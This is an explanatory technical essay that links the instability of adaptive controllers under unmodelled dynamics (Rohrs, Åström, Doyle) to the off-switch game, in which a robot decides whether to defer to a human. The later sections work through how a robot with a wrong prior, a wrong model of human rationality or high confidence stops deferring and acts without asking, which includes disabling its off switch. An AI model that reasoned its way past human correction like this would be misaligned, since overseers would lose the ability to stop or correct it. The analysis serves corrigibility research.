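# When a wrong model ends deference: off-switch results and the instability of adaptive controllers

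## Acting on a model that may be wrong

Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a machine will behave well. They describe the machine and its surroundings in a mathematical model, then show that nothing the model allows leads to bad behaviour. But if the model is wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee that the real machine will behave well.

Two fields have faced this question. In adaptive control, engineers build controllers that adjust their own settings while running, for systems such as aircraft and motors. Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982 that some of these controllers, despite proofs of stability, could become unstable on systems slightly different from their models. In AI safety, researchers have designed robots that let a person switch them off because the robots are unsure what the person wants. The proof that such a robot will allow this was worked out for a simple "off-switch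 game" and depends on what the robot believes about people.

### Feedback, and controllers that tune themselves

The University of Illinois lecture slides *Introduction to Control* begin with cruise control. The driver chooses a speed, a sensor measures the car's actual speed, and a controller uses the difference to set the throttle. The car is the plant, meaning the system under control. The throttle affects the car's speed, which in turn affects the throttle, and this circular influence is called feedback. Without feedback, the designer would have to calculate in advance a fixed throttle angle that should give 100 km/h. That angle would be wrong with extra passengers, on a hill or in a wind, and the designer's equations for the engine and tyres are also imprecise. With feedback, the controller opens the throttle further when the car slows on a hill, even though it has no information about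 the hill.

Feedback can also make a system unstable, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook. It defines a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Suppose the throttle responds late and the controller makes large corrections. By the time the extra power arrives, the car is already going too fast, so the controller cuts back too far, and each swing may be larger than the last.

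An ordinary cruise controller has fixed settings, so if it is tuned for an empty car, it may respond badly when the car is loaded. An adaptive controller adds a second loop around the first to adjust those settings. In what *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) calls the indirect version, the second loop estimates the controlled system's unknown parameters from its inputs and outputs, then recomputes the controller's settings from those estimates.

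For the car, let the unknown number θ* be one divided by the mass, so that acceleration equals θ* times the force φ. The controller holds an estimate θ, predicts the acceleration θφ, and subtracts the acceleration it measures, which leaves an error e. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, give the standard rule for updating such an estimate:

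dθ/dt = −γφe

Here γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Since e equals (θ − θ*)φ, the right-hand side is −γφ²(θ − θ*), so the estimate moves towards the true value θ*, but only while φ is nonzero. For example, a car cruising with no net force on it gives the controller no information about its mass.

### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

A household robot faces a similar problem, except that the unknown is a person's taste. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) imagine a robot that has to learn how much butter a woman likes in a risotto. The robot cannot observe her taste directly and sees only comparisons, such as that she prefers an amount of 6.5 to 3.5. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over many possible taste curves. Each comparison makes some curves more probable and others less, and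 the updated probabilities are called the posterior. In their illustration, eight comparisons already reshape the prior, and after thirty the average curve ranks the recipes as she does.

To update, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate taste by the probability that a person with that taste would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to sum to one. The second probability comes from the human model, which is the robot's assumption about how a person's choices depend on what she wants. A simple human model assumes that the person always chooses the option she prefers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a noisier model with a rationality parameter β. If one option is worth d more to the person than the other, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/β)). When β is close to zero, she nearly always picks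 the better option, and when β is very large, she picks almost at random.

The robot's confidence about what its owner wants can depend heavily on the β it assumes. Suppose it gives even odds to her liking risotto rich or light, and that either way the dish she prefers is worth 2 units more to her. She then picks the rich one three times in a row. A robot that assumes β = 1 is now 99.8% sure that she likes it rich, while one that assumes β = 4 is 82% sure. If 4 is the right figure, the first robot has calculated correctly but is badly overconfident because it assumed the wrong β.

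### Errors inside the model and outside it

It matters a great deal whether the learner can correct the error in its model. In the car example, the mass was unknown, but the model included it as a parameter that could be estimated from data. This is parameter error. In structural error, no values of the model's parameters can make it match the truth. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) similarly distinguishes parametric from non-parametric uncertainty, in which it includes external disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the real plant that no setting of the model reproduces.

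Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg, its engine pushes with 3,000 newtons, and a steady headwind that the model leaves out pushes back with 600. The car accelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared. The update rule can adjust only the estimated mass, so it raises the estimate until the prediction fits, at 1,875 kg. The error is then zero and the learning stops. If the engine force now doubles, the model predicts 3.2 but the car accelerates at 3.6, so the estimate was wrong even though it fit the earlier data perfectly.

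Landau and colleagues simulate a subtler case. Their plant has a slow oscillating part and a fast part, and the model represents only the slow one. Partway through the run, the natural frequency of the slow part drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. A conventional controller with fixed settings then performs much worse. An adaptive controller eventually recovers its earlier performance, but a small, fast oscillation remains, which they attribute to the part of the plant missing from the model. Adaptation therefore corrects for the changed parameter but not for the structural error. Filtering the signals that drive the adaptation removes the oscillation and makes adaptation slightly slower. They add that, in practice, the model is often simpler than the plant.

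*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm that carries cups. Its owner wants the cups kept close to the table, so she pushes the arm down. None of the robot's hypotheses about what she might care about includes the distance to the table, so it treats the push as evidence for the hypotheses it does have. Carefully tracking its uncertainty among them doesn't help, because the probabilities sum to one over a list that omits the right answer.

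A prior can exclude the truth in the same way. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because updating only multiplies that probability. Enough evidence can usually overcome a low but positive starting probability, provided the human model is sound. A wrong β in the human model is just a parameter error if the robot learns β along with its owner's tastes. But if the designer has fixed β at the wrong value, no amount of watching the owner will change it, and the truth lies outside the robot's model.

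### Acting on the best guess, or on the whole posterior

A learner also has to act before it has finished learning. The simplest policy is certainty equivalence, acting as if the current estimate were true. Landau and colleagues describe it as the working principle of indirect adaptive control, and *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) still builds on it. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that the loss from acting on an estimate shrinks with the square of the parameter error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. However, this result assumes that the model has the right form and only its parameters are wrong.

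The alternative is to average over the posterior, choosing the action with the best expected result across everything the learner still thinks possible. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set the two policies side by side in a very small problem. A system sits at distance x from its target. An action u moves it by bu, and the controller does not know b, only that its mean is μ and its variance σ². In the simplest case, where acting costs nothing and the system otherwise stays put, the two rules are:

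- certainty equivalence: u = −x/μ
- averaging: u = −μx/(μ² + σ²)

With x = 10, μ = 1 and σ² = 1, the certainty-equivalent controller applies an input of −10 and the averaging controller applies −5. If b is really 1, the first reaches the target and the second stops halfway. If b is really 3, the first overshoots to −20 and the second only to −5. Averaging performs somewhat worse when the estimate is good, but its errors are smaller when the estimate is bad. When σ² is very large, however, the averaging controller hardly acts. Such small actions reveal almost nothing about b, so the uncertainty that keeps them small never goes away.

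Keeping the full posterior, rather than only its mean, matters when a robot can ask the person it serves. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance that a new dish is worth 3 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −2, for an average of 1. If the robot can only serve the dish or not, the average is all it needs, and it serves the dish whether or not it has kept the posterior. If it can first propose the dish to an owner who judges reliably, it serves the dish only when it is worth 3, and the expected value rises to 1.8. A robot that has kept only the average calculates no gain from proposing, and if it also assumes that its owner sometimes errs, it calculates an expected loss.

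Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated tasks with an imperfect human. A robot could defer by proposing an action and letting the person approve it or switch the robot off. The robot that kept only a point estimate never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough posterior sometimes did. However, a robot that acts on a point estimate can be obedient in the setting of Milli and colleagues, where the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot uses the estimate under which the orders so far are most probable, it is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot they consider, because the estimate is fitted to that order alone, without the influence of a prior.

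### What the guarantees promise

In both fields, if the truth lies in the class that the model describes, the guarantee holds and the loop is stable or the robot defers. For adaptive control, Landau and colleagues state this condition as a fundamental hypothesis that, for every possible value of the plant's parameters, some setting of a controller with a fixed structure achieves the required performance. Adaptation then only has to search for that setting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the robot is uncertain what the person wants, that the person is at least somewhat rational, and that the robot's initial belief matches the distribution from which the person's wants are drawn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the robot's part of these conditions as calibrated uncertainty, and cites work by Carey for the point that a robot with a wrong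 prior can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

The parallel between the two results is limited because stability describes how the plant behaves, whereas deference in the off-switch game depends on what the robot expects to gain from deferring, given its beliefs. False beliefs can raise or lower that expectation. For example, a robot that overrates its owner's judgement may defer more than it should.

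A wrong model doesn't always cause failure in either field, but it removes the assurance that the system will work. The result depends on how the model is wrong and by how much. Many cruise controllers work well with crude models of the engine. Some guarantees also allow for error. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the bound on how often an agent violates its safety requirements grows in proportion to the error in its learned objective, so a small error weakens the guarantee without voiding it. Using the bound still requires knowing how large the error can be.

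There are three proposed remedies. The first is to keep the learning agent and repair its model, for example by adding hypotheses or enabling the robot to detect when none of them fits. The second is to look for behaviour that works across a set of models rather than for one true model, as robust control does for a family of plants and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest doing for a class of human policies. The third is to have a separate override carry out shutdown commands regardless of what the robot believes about its owner.

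## Why adaptive controllers with stability proofs became unstable

The stability proofs that were questioned in the 1980s concerned model reference adaptive control. In this method, an engineer runs a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the real plant should, alongside the plant. The controller adjusts its settings based on the difference between the two outputs. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the motivation for the method to autopilots for fast aircraft, which fly in such varied conditions that fixed settings suit only a small part of their range.

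### Copying a reference model

For example, an engineer might believe that a motor's speed y responds to a voltage u according to dy/dt = −y + 2u, so that a steady voltage of 1 would eventually produce a speed of 2. Control engineers write s for "the rate of change of" and shorten this equation to y = [2/(s + 1)]u, where the fraction is the motor's transfer function. The reference model in this example is 3/(s + 3), which responds three times as fast and settles at exactly the commanded speed r.

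The controller sets the voltage using two adjustable numbers:

u = hr − Ky

Here h scales the command and K is the feedback gain. If the engineer's equation is right, h = 1.5 and K = 1 make the motor behave exactly like the reference model. In practice the motor's own numbers are unknown, so the controller finds these values with an adjustment law. Let e be the motor's speed minus the reference model's speed. Then:

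- dh/dt = −γer
- dK/dt = γey

Like the update rule for the car, these rules multiply the error by a signal and by the adaptation speed γ. When the motor runs too fast, the controller lowers h and raises K. An earlier rule of this kind, the MIT rule of 1958, had no stability proof and could cause instability.

The proof for this motor takes only a few lines. It uses Lyapunov's method, which looks for a quantity resembling stored energy and shows that it never increases. Write H for h − 1.5 and J for K − 1, the distances of the two settings from their ideal values. Subtracting the reference model's equation from the motor's gives

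de/dt = −3e + 2(Hr − Jy)

The rate of change of V = e²/2 + (H² + J²)/γ contains the term 2e(Hr − Jy) from the error and the term −2e(Hr − Jy) from the adjustment law. These cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². So V never rises, the settings stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error tends to zero, even if the settings never reach their ideal values.

### What the proofs took for granted

In the motor example, a wrong setting affects the error through a single lag, 2/(s + 3). For larger plants, the proofs of the late 1970s required this path to meet a more general condition called positive realness. When a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, usually with a different size and some delay. Engineers measure the delay as a phase lag, where 90° is a quarter of a cycle. At 180°, half a cycle, the output falls as the input rises. If a stable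 system is positive real, its output never leads or lags its input by more than 90° at any frequency. Input times output then cannot average negative over a cycle, so the system absorbs energy, as friction does, and never supplies it.

The adjustment mechanism has a related property called passivity, which means it can't give out more energy than it has taken in. If a passive mechanism forms a loop with a path that is strictly positive real (its phase stays strictly inside the 90° limits), the loop's total stored energy can only fall. The cancellation in V is a simple example of this argument.

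Engineers cannot check an unknown plant's equations for positive realness, so the proofs derived the property from what the engineer was supposed to know about the plant's poles and zeros. Poles are the values of s that make the transfer function's denominator zero, and zeros are the values that make its numerator zero. The number of poles is the plant's order, and the number of poles minus the number of zeros is its relative degree. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, set out the assumptions that the proofs shared. The engineer had to know the relative degree exactly and have an upper bound on the order. For the settings to converge to their ideal values, the inputs also had to vary enough. In digital versions, the plant's delay had to be a known whole number of sampling periods.

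The relative degree matters because, in plants with ordinary stable poles and zeros, each unit of it adds 90° of lag at high frequencies. An engineer who knows the relative degree can design the controller so that the error path is positive real. Landau and colleagues use the term "ideal case" for when such assumptions hold.

Rohrs and colleagues objected that no physical plant meets the assumptions of the stability proofs. Every plant has some fast behaviour that the engineer has left out of the model, and models are least accurate about phase at high frequencies, where the proofs rely on it. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that positive realness is not robust either, since small neglected time constants can destroy it.

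The example that Rohrs and colleagues used shows how little it takes. Their model of the plant is the motor above, 2/(s + 1), and their true plant multiplies this by

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

For slow signals, the extra factor acts much like a delay of 0.13 seconds. At 1 radian per second, it shrinks a sine wave by less than half a percent and delays it by 7.5°, so slow tests would hardly reveal it. Its response barely oscillates and dies out about 15 times as fast as the motor's. But it adds two poles, which raises the relative degree from one to three.

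With feedback gain K, the modelled motor has its only pole at −(1 + 2K). Every positive K makes it stable, and a larger K only makes it faster. For the true plant, the poles are the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0

A standard test, the Routh criterion, shows that such a loop is stable only if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458K, so K must stay below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The engineer's model does not include this limit.

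### Multiply, integrate, multiply

A wrong model would matter less if the adaptation kept K well below 17, but Rohrs and colleagues showed that nothing in the mechanism does this. The controller computes each setting by integrating the product of a signal and the error over time, then multiplies the setting by the same signal to form part of the voltage. For a signal w and adaptation speed 1, the error e therefore contributes w(t)∫w(τ)e(τ)dτ to the feedback, apart from the sign.

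Sine waves show what this does. Let the signal be w = b + c sin ωt and the error be e = a sin ωt. The three steps give:

- multiply: ab sin ωt + ac/2 − (ac/2) cos 2ωt
- integrate: (ac/2)t, plus terms that stay bounded
- multiply again: (abc/2)t + (ac²/2)t sin ωt, plus terms that stay bounded

The error has a constant size a, but the feedback contains a wave of the same frequency whose size grows as ac²t/2. Dividing by a gives the gain at this frequency, c²t/2, which for c = 1 is 5 after ten seconds and 50 after a hundred. The gain grows without limit, which is what Rohrs and colleagues mean by an infinite-gain operator. If the error is out of step with the signal by an angle φ, the growth rate is multiplied by cos φ, so the growth disappears only when they are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart.

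An ordinary integrator also has unlimited gain, but only for a constant input, and engineers have long experience designing around that. In an adaptive controller, the multiplications move the unlimited gain to whatever frequency the signal and the error share.

The proofs could tolerate infinite gain because passivity and positive realness don't depend on gain. If the phase shift of the rest of the loop stays within 90°, even an enormous gain is harmless. Once the lag exceeds 90°, the proofs no longer apply, and engineers usually resort to keeping the loop gain small at frequencies where they distrust the model. The small-gain theorem makes that approach rigorous, but it can't be used to prove stability for a loop containing an element with infinite gain.

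### Two ways to lose stability

Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations at K = 0.65 and h = 1.14. The true loop is stable with those settings held fixed, but the path from setting errors to speed errors lags by more than 90° above about 4 radians per second. The lag is 133° at 8 radians per second and 180° at 16.1.

A command at the critical frequency of 16.1 can destabilise the loop because the feedback lags by half a cycle and reinforces the error it should oppose. The gain around the loop keeps rising, and once it exceeds one, the oscillation grows very quickly. In the simulation, this happened while the settings were still at values that would be safe according to a linear analysis. A disturbance at the same frequency can have the same effect.

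A disturbance at another frequency can cause instability more slowly, by making the controller's settings drift. The controller measures the disturbance together with the speed, so the disturbance appears both in the error and in the signal that multiplies the error. The product of the two has a constant part, which the integrator accumulates. The gain K therefore rises slowly until the loop becomes unstable.

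The paper tests both mechanisms on the motor example, with the adaptation speed set to 1:

| Command r | Disturbance | Time plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable, through phase |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable, through phase |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | unstable, through drift |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | 1,120 s | unstable, through drift |

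The run with a constant disturbance is simple enough to follow by hand. The command is zero, so the reference model stays at zero and the error equals the measured speed. The adjustment law becomes dK/dt = e², which is never negative, so K can only rise. As long as the loop is stable and K changes slowly, the error settles at 3/(1 + 2K). Putting this into the adjustment law gives

(1 + 2K)³ = 2.3³ + 54t

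and K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. During that time the error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1. Measured by the error it is meant to reduce, the controller is getting better right up to the point at which it becomes unstable. In the engineer's model it would be getting better too, since there a higher K is always safe.

The number 54 in this formula is six times the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long. Rohrs and colleagues state the same inverse-square rule and stress that a smaller disturbance, if it persists, only delays the instability. How far the settings must drift depends on the missing dynamics. In another run, Rohrs and colleagues replaced the extra factor with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which is slower and less damped. This lowered the limit on K from 17 to about 4.4, and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t made the loop unstable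 in about the same time as the larger one had earlier. Drift does not always end in permanent instability. In some systems the oscillation itself pulls the settings back, causing repeated outbreaks known as bursting.

Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the plant's output left the basic problem unchanged, and that filtering the error only lowered the frequency of the destabilising input. They found infinite-gain operators in four families of continuous-time algorithms and obtained matching results for three families of digital ones, including the self-tuning regulator that Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark introduced in 1973.

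### The dispute over what the example showed

The first published conclusions were much stronger than those of 1985. The doctoral thesis behind the work, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), called the practical consequences of the infinite gain disastrous. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence, because instability would set in "with a high probability". In the paper's simulations, disturbances of only a few millionths were enough to cause instability.

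Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic pointed out errors in those simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and published corrected runs with disturbances of 0.5 and 3.0. The constant disturbance was now a million times larger than the original three millionths, which by the inverse-square rule would have taken about 25 million years to destabilise the motor. The correction did not affect the mathematical point that the size of the disturbance changes only the timing, but it removed the support for the suggestion that an imperceptible disturbance would quickly wreck a real controller.

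By 1985 the authors had also softened their verdict. In 1983 they had written that the algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In 1985 they limited that claim to algorithms implemented exactly as published, and called for research into how working adaptive systems differed from those they had analysed. They accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. They also acknowledged that sufficiently varied inputs might overcome some of the problems, but warned that such a system might tolerate only extremely small errors.

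The journal printed a reply by Åström (1985), *A Commentary on the C. E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, directly after the article. He accepted that the instability was real but thought that infinite gain did not fully capture it. He attributed the behaviour to the controller having to learn two settings from a command that contained enough information for only one. A constant command shows only how the motor behaves at a steady speed, and in the example that speed is right anywhere on the line h = K + ½. The line includes the ideal pair for the modelled motor, K = 1 and h = 1.5, but also K = 17 and h = 17.5, where the true loop is about to become unstable. Because a constant command can't distinguish between these points, even a small disturbance can push the settings along the line.

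Åström's remedy was persistent excitation, meaning input varied enough to determine all the unknown settings. A sine wave is enough for two settings, but its frequency has to be low. This follows from the motor's equations. If the command is a pure sine wave of frequency ω, only one pair of settings makes the true motor match the reference model:

- K = (548 + 28ω²)/458
- h = 3(259 − ω²)/458

At 1 radian per second, K is 1.26 and h is 1.69, close to the values for the modelled motor. K rises to 5.1 at 8 radians per second and to 17.0 at 16.1, where h is zero and the system is at the edge of instability. As with the car whose estimated mass was too high because of a headwind, the controller can match the data perfectly and still arrive at bad settings, because the match holds only at the frequency in the data. The high-frequency command in the first simulation was varied, but it supplied information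 from a range where the model was badly wrong.

Åström granted that engineers can't always choose the command. He suggested monitoring its content and, when it isn't informative, either adding small test signals or switching off the adaptation. He described these schemes as versions of a common-sense rule, "don't fit a model to bad data", and noted that several practical adaptive controllers already used them. In 2005, Brian Anderson returned to the dispute in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*, arguing that positive realness was sufficient but not necessary for stability and that adaptive controllers were already working in real applications.

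The simulations support the point about sufficiency, since no instability appeared with the command at 8 radians per second even though the error path was well outside the 90° limit. The example shows that controllers covered by the proofs can become unstable when the model leaves out something small and ordinary. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Rohrs and colleagues chose the inputs to bring out the two mechanisms. They originally spoke of a high probability but had not measured it. Åström's remedy has a drawback for any machine meant to hold something constant, because the test signals that keep the learning accurate also disturb the thing being controlled.

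Engineers also changed the adaptation laws. For example, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that keeping the adjustable feedback setting within suitable fixed limits keeps every signal bounded, for any bounded command, in a class of plants that includes this one. Neglected dynamics remain an active research problem, as *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) shows.

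### An optimal controller with a full posterior

The controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied keep one current value for each setting and no record of how uncertain that value is. A counterexample from 1978 shows that a controller that updates its beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them is not necessarily safer.

The example comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, where the plant is linear, the costs are quadratic, and Gaussian noise affects both the plant and the measurements. The controller can't see the plant's full state, such as its positions and speeds, so it uses a Kalman filter to calculate the exact posterior over the state from the measurements so far. The optimal controller then multiplies the posterior mean by fixed gains. It needs only the mean because certainty equivalence is exactly optimal for this class of problems.

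When the controller measures the full state, the optimal linear-quadratic design has a guaranteed stability margin. The strength of the control input can double, or fall to about half, without making the loop unstable, and with a single input it can rise without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

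Doyle's plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and the controller measures only the first:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + noise
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + the same noise
- measurement = x₁ + measurement noise

The plant noise has intensity σ and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The optimal input minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². It equals −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects each estimate by p times the gap between the actual and predicted measurements, where p = 2 + √(4 + σ).

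Now suppose that the actuator is slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumes, so that an input u has the effect of mu. The filter still assumes m = 1. The stability of the loop depends on a fourth-degree polynomial whose last two coefficients are

- f + p − 4 + 2(m − 1)fp
- 1 + (1 − m)fp

Both must be positive for the loop to be stable. With q = σ = 60, f and p are both 10, and the last coefficient becomes 1 + 100(1 − m). An actuator just over 1% stronger than expected makes this negative and the loop unstable. Doyle could make the tolerable error as small as he liked by raising q and σ. No choice of q and σ in this example gives a comfortable margin, because f and p always exceed 4, so an actuator 6.25% too strong always makes the loop unstable.

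The notes *doyle counterexample* compare a controller that uses a Kalman filter with one that measures the full state, for q = σ = 1. With the Kalman filter, the system is stable only if the actuator's strength is between 0.92 and 1.06 times its assumed value. With the full state measured, the range is from 0.47 to infinity. A digital version of the example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) has an upper limit of 1.0007, so an increase of less than 0.1% is enough to destabilise it.

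The filter calculates correctly, but its model allows only for noise and uncertainty about the state, and treats the strength of the actuator as certain. When the plant moves further than predicted, the filter can attribute the difference only to noise or a wrong estimate of the state. It corrects the estimate on that basis, and the controller acts on the result. The error lies outside the model, as the distance to the table did for the robot arm. If the designer made m an unknown with its own prior, the problem would no longer be LQG control, and the simple optimal solution would not apply.

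Designing the filter for more noise isn't a reliable cure either. Doyle pointed out that engineers often assumed extra plant noise, hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in his example this shrinks the margin. According to *doyle counterexample*, raising σ to 10¹² cuts the tolerable increase in actuator strength to about two parts in ten million. In a variant of the design in the same notes, an equally extreme value restores almost the whole margin of the full-state controller, so the result depends on which kind of uncertainty the designer adds. Doyle suggested that carefully chosen fictitious noise might improve robustness, though the filter would no longer be optimal for the stated model.

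Doyle's result, like that of Rohrs and colleagues, shows that robustness is not guaranteed, but it does not show that every design is fragile. He concluded that engineers must check the margins of each LQG design separately. He also noted that the problem can occur in plants that are stable without control, unlike the one in his example. The problem still matters in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for mirror alignment in the LIGO gravitational-wave detector. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so a small extra delay could make it unstable.

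More data can reduce the model's error, but fragile plants may need a great deal of it. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on how much worse than the optimal controller a fixed linear controller learned from recorded data must perform, whatever the learning method. The bound grows with the sensitivity of the optimal controller to the unknown parameters and shrinks as the data become more informative about them. Using variants of Doyle's example, they show when a fragile plant requires very large amounts of data. Their results also suggest that, with enough data, certainty equivalence is about as good as any method can be, again provided that the true plant is among the models the learner considers.

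## Why a robot with a wrong prior or a wrong model of people stops deferring

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two players, a person and a robot, and a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows what the action is worth to her, but she can't write her tastes down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's aim is to get her as much value as possible, so the two share one payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

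- act without asking, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, by proposing the action and waiting, which yields U if the person lets it go ahead and 0 if she presses the off switch

Acting without asking stands for anything that keeps the person from intervening, including disabling the switch.

### With a rational person, deferring is never worse

A rational person lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, it expects her to approve 60% of the time, and in those cases the room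 is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better of the other two options, which here is 18 − 10 = 8. All of it comes from the 40% of cases in which the human refuses, where deferring stops the robot from booking a room worth −20 on average.

In general, a rational person's choice replaces U with the larger of U and 0. The average of this larger value can't be less than the average of U or less than 0. So Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds even for a robot that is very confident the action is good. They compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

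The switch is valuable because the person presses it for a reason. If lightning triggered it with a fixed probability, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of U on average, so the robot would do better to act when the average U is positive and switch itself off when it is negative. The person also needs to know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

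Even a robot with badly wrong beliefs about U will defer in this version of the game. The proof assumes only that the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes and believes the person never makes mistakes. A wrong prior can make the robot stop deferring once it allows for human error.

### A person who sometimes makes mistakes

Some people shouldn't have the final say over a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler couldn't judge whether it was driving badly, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

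For less extreme cases, they use the noisy human model described earlier. The person lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the rationality parameter. She often errs when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

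The symbols mean the following:

- E is an average over the robot's belief about U.
- π′ is the slope of π, or how much her probability of allowing the action rises when the action is worth slightly more to her.
- C is a correction, in which she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

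The derivation of this starts with the value of deferring, E[πU]. When U is normally distributed, a standard identity splits this value into μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and μE[π] is −|μ| times the probability of a correction.

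The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from her corrections if they came at random. The term σ²E[π′] is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U. This gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain about U and when her choices respond more strongly to U.

For example, suppose two robots face the same person (β = 1) and expect the same value from an action (μ = 1), and differ only in how confident they are about that value. The less confident robot, with σ = 2, calculates Δ = 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21, so it defers. The more confident robot, with σ = 0.5, calculates Δ = 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so it acts without asking.

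A designer can't solve this by making the robot unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves customers whose tastes it can observe only with noise. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had several actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

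### How confident is too confident

A version with only two outcomes makes it easier to see how confidence ends deference. Suppose the robot believes that its action gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l. It also believes that the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Then:

- acting is worth pg − (1 − p)l
- deferring is worth p(1 − ε)g − (1 − p)εl

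Deferring therefore beats acting by (1 − p)(1 − ε)l − pεg. This is the harm that her correct refusals prevent, minus the benefit lost through her mistaken ones. When acting is better than switching off, the robot defers only if ε is below the deference threshold

ε* = (1 − p)l / [(1 − p)l + pg]

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

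| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Expected value of acting | Deference threshold (ε*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 34.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.2% |
| 0.999 | 9.89 | 1.0% |
| 0.9999 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

When a robot is highly confident, reducing its doubt to a tenth also reduces the human error rate it will tolerate to about a tenth. A person who errs 5% of the time would keep control over a robot that is 99% sure but not over one that is 99.9% sure.

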